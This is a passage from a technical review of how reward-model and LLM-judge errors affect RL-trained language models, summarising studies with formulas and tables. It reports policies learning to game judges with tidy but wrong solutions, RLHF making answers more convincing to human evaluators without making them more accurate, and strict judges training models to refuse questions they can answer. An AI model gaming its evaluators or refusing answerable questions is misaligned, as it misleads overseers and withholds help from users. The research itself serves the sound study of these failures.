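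Exact ties are rare in learned rewards, but Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several answers have nearly equal value and nothing constrains the policy, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy abruptly from one answer to another. A gap of 0.01 changes the odds by only 11% when $\beta = 0.1$, but by a factor of 22,000 when $\beta = 0.001$. Xu shows that entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, restores stability but makes the policy's behaviour more random. Xu also uses the theory to explain why models ignore format and length limits. If the reward counts only correctness, compliant and non-compliant answers tie, and a small incidental preference can decide between them. A small bonus for compliance could break the tie in favour of compliant answers.

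### What changes when training stops early

The formula describes the best possible policy, and developers usually stop training well before reaching it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed what happens along the way under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that most reward-based training uses. In their simplest case, the number that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

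$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\,\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A wrong answer that the policy gives 5% of the time, scored 0.5 above the right one, grows at a rate of 0.024. If the policy gives it only 0.1% of the time, the rate is 0.0005, about 48 times slower. The best policy would still give that rare answer 13% of the time, but a short training run may hardly change it. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers have a negligible effect over any fixed training time. The longer the training, the rarer the answers have to be.

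An inflated score can be harmless if it stays below the average score for answers to the same question. If a wrong answer should score 0 but receives 0.3 while the average is 0.6, training generally still makes that answer less likely. On a harder question where the average is 0.1, the same 0.3 would make the wrong answer more likely.

Some reward errors help training. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers meet every constraint and receive a reward of 1, 30% meet half of them and receive 0.5, and the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.16. Half-compliant answers grow at a rate of 0.102 and fully compliant ones at 0.008, so the policy moves mainly towards half compliance. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. A judge that wrongly gave the half-compliant answers 0 would prevent this stall. In experiments, they found that rewarding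 partly correct answers can hurt training when the starting policy produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones.

These proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Given these proofs, any count of a judge's errors that ignores the policy is unlikely to predict the result of training. The researchers also developed versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm. These usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

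### Filtering with a lenient judge

When developers use a judge to filter training data, the calculation is simpler. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts all of these and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 20% of the policy's answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 65% of the wrong ones, which is close to the rates at which some process reward models accept wrong steps. The judge then accepts 20% + 52% = 72% of all answers, and only 28% of those are right. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the judge could accept no more than 2.8% of the wrong ones. On an easier question, where 80% of the answers are right, 86% of the answers the same judge accepts are right. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on questions that the policy usually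 gets wrong.

Repeating the filtering helps only if the judge's errors are random. Suppose a policy trained on the accepted answers exactly reproduces their mix of right and wrong answers, and the same judge filters its new answers. If every wrong answer has an independent 65% chance of passing, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54, in each round. After five rounds, 68% of the accepted answers are right. But if the judge always accepts some kinds of wrong answer and always rejects the others, the first round removes every error it can detect, and the share of right answers stays at 28% in later rounds.

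Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on the filtered data. If 20% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 40% of the right answers and no wrong ones is 88% accurate. So is a judge that accepts all the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. All the answers the first judge accepts are right, compared with 62.5% of those the second accepts.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

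Accuracy in ranking pairs has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They treated each model as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward a policy kept when optimised for the copy.

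Reward model accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the retained gain in best-of-N sampling and 0.64 in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By the usual reading of a squared correlation, differences in accuracy account for about 57% and 41% of the variation in retained gain. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

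The link was much weaker for maths. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the maths result in best-of-N but only 0.15 in PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted the PPO maths result better, at 0.31. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO. In best-of-N, the policy doesn't change, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt can't affect results on another.

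Overoptimisation is the loss that comes from optimising an imperfect reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues trace the term to 2022 work by Leo Gao and others. The simplest explanation treats the score as true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise vary by the same amount, accuracy is 75% and half of any gain in score reflects higher quality. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain does. Under this model, quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

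In some of the experiments, true reward barely declined as best-of-N drew more answers, as predicted. When Wen, Lou and colleagues used a different model to supply the true reward, that reward fell for nearly all the copies, even though their accuracy was similar. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, which requires errors that become more common among the highest-scoring answers, as they would if the search found a blind spot in the reward model. In a more recent example, from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them quickly made the policy worse in PPO.

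Best-of-N is safer than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among answers the policy already gives. If a reward model ranks a wrong answer first, best-of-16 returns that answer whenever it appears among the 16 samples. This happens 56% of the time if the policy gives the answer with a probability of 5%, and 1.6% of the time if the probability is 0.1%. In reinforcement learning, each update can make the answer more likely in the next batch.

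### Accurate scores that are too close together

Even a perfect ranking can make a poor training signal. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in exactly the right order. Its accuracy is 100%, but the scores are so close that training hardly changes the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

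$$\text{(average reward variance)}^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. This applies to gains in both the reward model's score and the true reward.

Researchers tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They put all the rewards on a common scale and built a compressed version of the true reward, which kept its rankings but reduced the gaps between scores.

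| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, progress under the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the policy's true reward sometimes fell.

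After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on other models' answers, which most benchmarks measure, correlated at −0.51. Variance and accuracy combined reached 0.94. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. The negative correlation is therefore partly a product of the design and doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

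The effect also depends on the training method. In best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In group-based training, dividing rewards by their standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues also found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy being trained. Among these, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

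High variance in reward scores helps only if it comes from differences in the qualities the policy should learn. A judge that ignores the steps of a solution gives the same score to a sound and an unsound derivation of 1/4. Its scores may still vary widely with length or final answer, and the policy will then learn quickly about those but nothing about the steps.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

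Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called PPE and compared reward models' scores on it with real users' votes on the policies trained from those models. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

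The table shows the resulting Arena scores and how often each reward model picked a correct answer over an incorrect one. The instruction pairs come from IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check.

| Reward model | Correct on maths pairs | Correct on instruction pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 62% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 57% | 1209 |
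| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 64% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 62% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 58% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 54% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 62% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 63% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect. The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Among these top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies, possibly because developers had tuned their models to RewardBench until its scores no longer reflected general quality.

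PPE's own measures did better, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average score, and they suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. This explanation would apply more strongly to PPO than to their experiment, in which the policy trained on a fixed set of answers. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine results, so some of the best correlations are probably partly due to luck.

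In a larger test for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tasks. Scores on the benchmark's maths section predicted results on maths and coding especially well.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse policies, but above a fairly modest level, higher scores made little difference. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged near 60.

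Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to hurt performance. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also did worse. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, so the experiment did not test more distant model families. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the published reward model.

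A benchmark closer to the intended use can better predict how well a trained policy performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained Tulu policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Lai and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy only weakly predicted the performance of the policy trained with it. A score that also required the judge's reasons to be sound had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome on HelpSteer3.

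### Faults that the outcome measures also miss

A correlation between benchmark scores and results can show the effect of a fault only if the measure of results detects that fault. The maths tests in RewardBench 2's best-of-16 experiment compare only final answers. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore good evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that select correct answers, but it is not evidence that the reasoning behind those answers is sound. Chatbot Arena votes have a related problem, since people often miss errors, especially in assertive answers.

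Experiments that simulate the true reward with a reward model can completely hide errors that all their reward models share. The ten reward models of Wen, Lou and colleagues started from the same language model and were trained on versions of the same data. If none of them detected an invalid step, the policy could produce more and more invalid steps without losing any "true" reward. The same applies to faults that ArmoRM fails to detect in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, where it serves as the true reward.

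For constraints, the main difficulty is that the reward models were too similar in accuracy. In the PPE experiment, they scored between 54% and 64% on instruction pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between this accuracy and the Arena score, calculated from the figures in the table, is 0.16, compared with 0.75 for maths accuracy. That could mean that voters care little about constraints, but it could equally mean that none of the nine reward models checked constraints well enough to make a difference. RewardBench 2 also predicted best-of-16 results on IFEval less well than results on most other tasks. IF-RewardBench, which tests constraints specifically, did predict compliance in its best-of-8 test, but that test did not train the policy on the scores.

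The reward models in these comparisons also differ in size, starting model and training data, and any of those differences could have affected the policy. To isolate the effect of a reward model's errors, researchers would have to train copies of the same policy with reward models that differ only in whether they detect a particular fault, then count how often that fault appears in each copy's answers.

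## Training experiments on questions with a correct answer

Questions with a known answer let researchers isolate the effect of a judge's errors. They train a policy on the judge's verdicts and use the answer key only to measure how often the policy is right. Suppose a judge passes 60 of a policy's 100 answers before training and 85 afterwards, but 50 are correct both times. Training has then raised the pass rate without making the policy more accurate, and at least 35 of the 85 passed answers are wrong.

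When accuracy doesn't improve, the judge may be the cause, but the training may also have been too short to teach the policy anything under any reward. To distinguish these cases, the best experiments also train a copy of the policy with the same settings but with the answer key as its reward. Unlike the comparison that Mang and colleagues made with their Rubric Reward Model, these experiments check only final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning behind correct answers became less sound.

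### An early experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments (in one version, votes from Chatbot Arena). The other wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two easiest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged answers from the first model, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs from the second, with ten minutes for each.

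Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers about passages, up from 47%. They accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers used correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

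These figures are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Better evidence comes from experiments in 2026 that used language models as judges.

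### Higher approval at the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process once. On the 1,319 test problems, which were not used in training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

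That accuracy is far below the 84% that Qwen3-4B scored on a variant of the test with its reasoning mode on. Zhou switched that mode off and made the model reply in a fixed format, with a final answer and a short trace of the working. Suppressing the reasoning makes the policy usually wrong, as a policy would be on problems at the edge of its ability, without changing the problems or the judge.

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $g$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $a(1-g) + (1-a)f$, so the pass rate exceeds the accuracy by

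$$(1-a)\,f - a\,g \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, the judge accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so only 28% of the answers it accepted were right. After training, in the run Zhou describes in most detail, it accepted 91% of the wrong answers, and only 21% of the answers it accepted were right. The judge was therefore poor from the start, and training made it worse on this policy's answers.

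A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no experiment could break the limit of $1-a$, which Zhou presents as a falsifiable bound. How close the gap between approval and accuracy comes to that limit is more informative. The gap reached 73.5 of a possible 79.1 points with reasoning suppressed, but only 8.6 of a possible 16.4 with reasoning on. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers with reasoning on, but the policy gave far fewer of them. The gap can therefore be small even when the judge is poor, if the policy is good.

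To check that the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded exact agreement with the answer key instead. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed. The control also shows that the model could learn little mathematics in such a short training run under any reward. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence against the judge than the growth in false acceptances.

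The wrong answers that the judge newly accepted were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding can't explain the result. The newly accepted answers had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic. Zhou also ran the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The judge's false-acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs, but it didn't rise in the other two.

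Selecting answers with a judge can produce a similar gap even without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself. When Zhou drew one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. When the judge chose the best of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

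### Why a panel of judges didn't help

A natural defence is to use several judges from different developers and accept an answer only if they all accept it. Zhou showed the trained policy's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table gives the results of one run on the full test set.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
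|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The 55% comes from the run most favorable to the panel, and the average over three runs is 65%. The policy had trained only on Qwen3-4B's verdicts, so the rise for Llama and Gemma shows that it didn't just learn that judge's quirks.

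The table suggests that the panel accepted so many wrong answers mainly because each judge often accepted them on its own, although Zhou calls these errors a shared blind spot. If the three judges erred independently, all of them would accept a wrong answer in $0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$, or about 47%, of cases, and the actual figure was only 8 points higher.

After the policy was trained with the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't one of the panel's three judges, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, so the policy apparently learned to write errors that also convince a judge it wasn't trained against.

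### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the policy's. When Qwen3-4B was only told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers on a subset of 128 problems. That fell to 1.2% when it first had to write "My answer:" and a result. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

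Once the judge has settled on an answer of its own and accepts only a match, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems, then

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so it should accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The actual rate was even lower because two solvers seldom make the same mistake. The recomputing judge accepted wrong answers at ten times this limit, so its solutions can't have been independent of the answer it was checking.

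Zhou also tested an extreme version as the reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat with this reward and nearly flat with the answer key.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problems. The judge solved 93% of them and the policy 20%, because Zhou had suppressed reasoning in the policy but not in the judge. Checking the policy's answers against such a judge's is close to using an answer key. A developer training the strongest model available has no judge with a comparable advantage. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23 in the best-of-16 test. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points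 to 64. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that their judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none.

Part of the benefit may also come from longer reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could use up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the ordinary judge could use only 256. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet work for essays or open-ended advice.

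### How quickly the policy exploits a judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used judges that were separate from the policy and stayed fixed during training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, and trained the policy on GSM8K two to four times for each, for 42 runs in all. Given a problem and a solution, the judge answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. The reward increased with the judge's confidence in "Yes", and nothing penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point.

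Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at first, so Wang measured how far each one had moved towards accepting all of them. If the false-acceptance rate is $f_0$ at the start and $f$ later, the measure is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

A judge that initially accepts 27% of wrong answers reaches $h = 0.3$ when it accepts 49% of them. The onset in the table is the first step at which $h$ reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive measurements. False acceptances come from training, and accuracy is measured on 200 new problems.

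| Judge | Policy | Steps to onset | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 14 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 17 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 17 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 23 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 49 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 18 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 47% |
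| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 23 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 45 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | Not applicable | Not applicable | 33% → 32% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | Not applicable | Not applicable | 61% → 65% |

Each step used 64 answers, so the weakest judge in the table began to fail before the policy had written 1,000. Most of the answers it accepted were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy calculated all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the solution.

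The answer-key runs show which losses the judges caused. On a larger set of 500 new problems, training on the key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, plus or minus about 4. No judge produced a clear gain, so the judges' errors kept this policy from improving as it could have with the same training. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear gain even with the key, so the better judges did not cause its flat accuracy. Its accuracy hardly changed with the key but fell to 9% under the weakest judge, so that judge did cause the fall.

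A developer who watched only the training answers could have missed the problem, because their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four combinations and traced most of the rise to the policy's random samples becoming more like the answer that was already its first choice. When the policy always gave its first choice, its accuracy on new problems barely changed.

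Wang also tested whether the capability gap between judge and policy affects how quickly the policy exploits the judge. The quality of the judge itself seems to matter more. The small policy reached $h = 0.5$ after 26 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, while the larger policy took 90 steps with the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the greater advantage over its policy. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but size doesn't reliably predict this across families. Against the same small policy, the final value of $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B. With only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of judge quality from that of the capability gap, and only one combination had a judge smaller than the policy.

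How often the starting policy produces an exploitable kind of answer also affects which flaw it exploits first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied that frequency by the judge's false-acceptance rate and correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs with an exploit.

### Teaching a model when to say "I don't know"

A judge can also damage a policy by rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied both kinds of error in 814 training runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to see which of them affect answers to questions outside the training set. Each run trained one of these models on 750 short factual questions from one of three collections, and the researchers then tested it on about 750 others.

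The policy could answer a question or say "I don't know". Its reward was 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 if it said "I don't know". With a perfect grader, an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p$, so answering earns more than saying "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.5.

Five language models of about the policies' size served as judges, and each returned a probability that an answer was correct. At the natural threshold of 50%, they were too lenient to teach this lesson. The Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on the PopQA collection, and Llama learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. They tested three settings, in which a judge accepted as many of the untrained policy's answers as the answer key did, 50% of them, or 35% of them. The 35% setting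 required a threshold of about 98% for the Qwen judge.

Strictness has an unavoidable cost. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts only a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. Before training, 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right. At the 35% setting, the Qwen judge in practice accepted 37% of the answers, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right ones, however much it knew. But its own doubts determined which right answers it rejected.

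The table shows Llama's results on new PopQA questions after training with different graders. The true reward is the same score calculated with the correct answers and multiplied by 100. The last column covers capitals of former states that Llama knew before training.

| Grader | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | True reward | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
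| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 50% threshold | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | Under 1% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

The untrained model scored 80.7. As the Qwen judge became stricter, wrong answers almost disappeared, but the policy also stopped answering many questions it could have answered correctly.

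### Twelve answers about former capitals

Yue and Vance wrote a separate test that asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia. After training with the strictest Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. It refused to answer only 1% of the questions about present-day states.

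The training set contained only 17 questions about former capitals. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct, because its threshold was higher.

To show that these few verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers replaced the judge with a stored copy of another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals it knew. Rejecting four raised this to 85%, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 97%. Some of the loss comes from strictness in general, since Llama refused 31% even with none of the 12 rejected. Llama also lost about half of the former capitals under an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to make it say "I don't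 know" equally often.

A repeat with a more lenient grader gives cleaner evidence. Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the setting where it accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the known former capitals when they accepted the 12 answers and 90% when they rejected them. In both cases, it said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of ordinary new questions, so a developer would have seen no difference in how often it declined. Measured against the answer key, the reward fell by less than 3 points.

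When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused after training with the strictest Qwen judge, so it hadn't forgotten them. It had learned not to answer a kind of question. The judges only rejected answers to that kind of question more often than others, but Llama followed something close to a yes-or-no rule. It refused between 62% and 95% of the known former capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. Conversely, a strict OLMo judge rejected 46% of the known present-day capitals, but Llama refused only 5% of them after training.

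The damage extended beyond questions about capitals. After training with four strict judges, Llama refused to answer, on average, 83% of the new "In what country is X?" questions it had previously been surest about. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key.

These losses do not show in the overall figures because the judges mostly changed which answers the policies withheld, not how many. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

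### A jury with the same doubts

Yue and Vance also trained policies on the majority vote of five judges. The vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did. But when set to accept 35% of all answers, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former capitals, and the policies refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew.

This jury failed because its judges often rejected the same correct answers, whereas Zhou's panel failed mostly because every member accepted too much. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. When one of four strict judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

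In this test, the researchers trained only with the verdicts of a very strict jury. They also calculated the verdicts of a more lenient one, which rejected two of the 12 answers for one policy and four for the other. Training with those verdicts would probably have done less damage, though four rejections were enough to make Llama lose most of the category in the experiment with verdicts set by hand.

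When a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the answers, the policies refused none of the capitals they knew. The Qwen judge also avoided the problem when it could see the correct answer and used its normal threshold. The problem therefore seems to come from combining a weaker judge's uncertainty with a strict threshold.

### Using the model's own agreement

The proposed remedy needs no judge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the common answer as correct. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". If all 32 answers are "Belgrade", for example, the model is rewarded for giving that answer, regardless of how a judge would score answers to questions about Yugoslavia.

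Across six combinations of policy and question set, training with this reward gave a true score that was on average only 0.2 points lower than training with the answer key. However, Qwen refused to answer 9% of the questions about former capitals that it knew, and Llama refused 11%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the true score was 2 points higher than with this reward and the policies refused none of those questions, so this reward is mainly useful when developers have neither a strong judge nor reliable labels.

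Agreement between samples is a poor guide to correctness when a model is consistently wrong. Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA, another of the collections, where its answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. The method rewarded those answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained on the answer key. Requiring 27 agreeing samples fixed this, but finding the right number takes labelled questions. The method also only teaches a policy to act on confidence it already has, so it can't correct a wrong answer that all 32 samples share.

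An answer key can be the worse choice if it rejects valid answers because of their wording. On the third collection, NQ-open, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check accepted. Llama learned to say "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and scored below the untrained model. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model refusing every question.

### Which errors spread to new questions

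Yue and Vance found that false acceptances hardly affected new questions, which seems to contradict the other experiments. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones. But the judge in Zhou's experiment and the judges in Wang's accepted far more wrong answers on problems outside the training set. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang's small policy ended with 25% accuracy and a 91% pass rate on new problems, so the judge must have accepted at least 88% of the policy's wrong answers.

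The likely explanation is that a policy can reuse a style of answer but not a particular fact. Learning to present a faulty calculation as a short, tidy solution works on any maths problem, while learning to give a certain wrong author for one novel doesn't help with the next. Yue and Vance's measurements, which compare the effects of several grader errors on new questions and on training questions, support this.

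| Grader's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen at random | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

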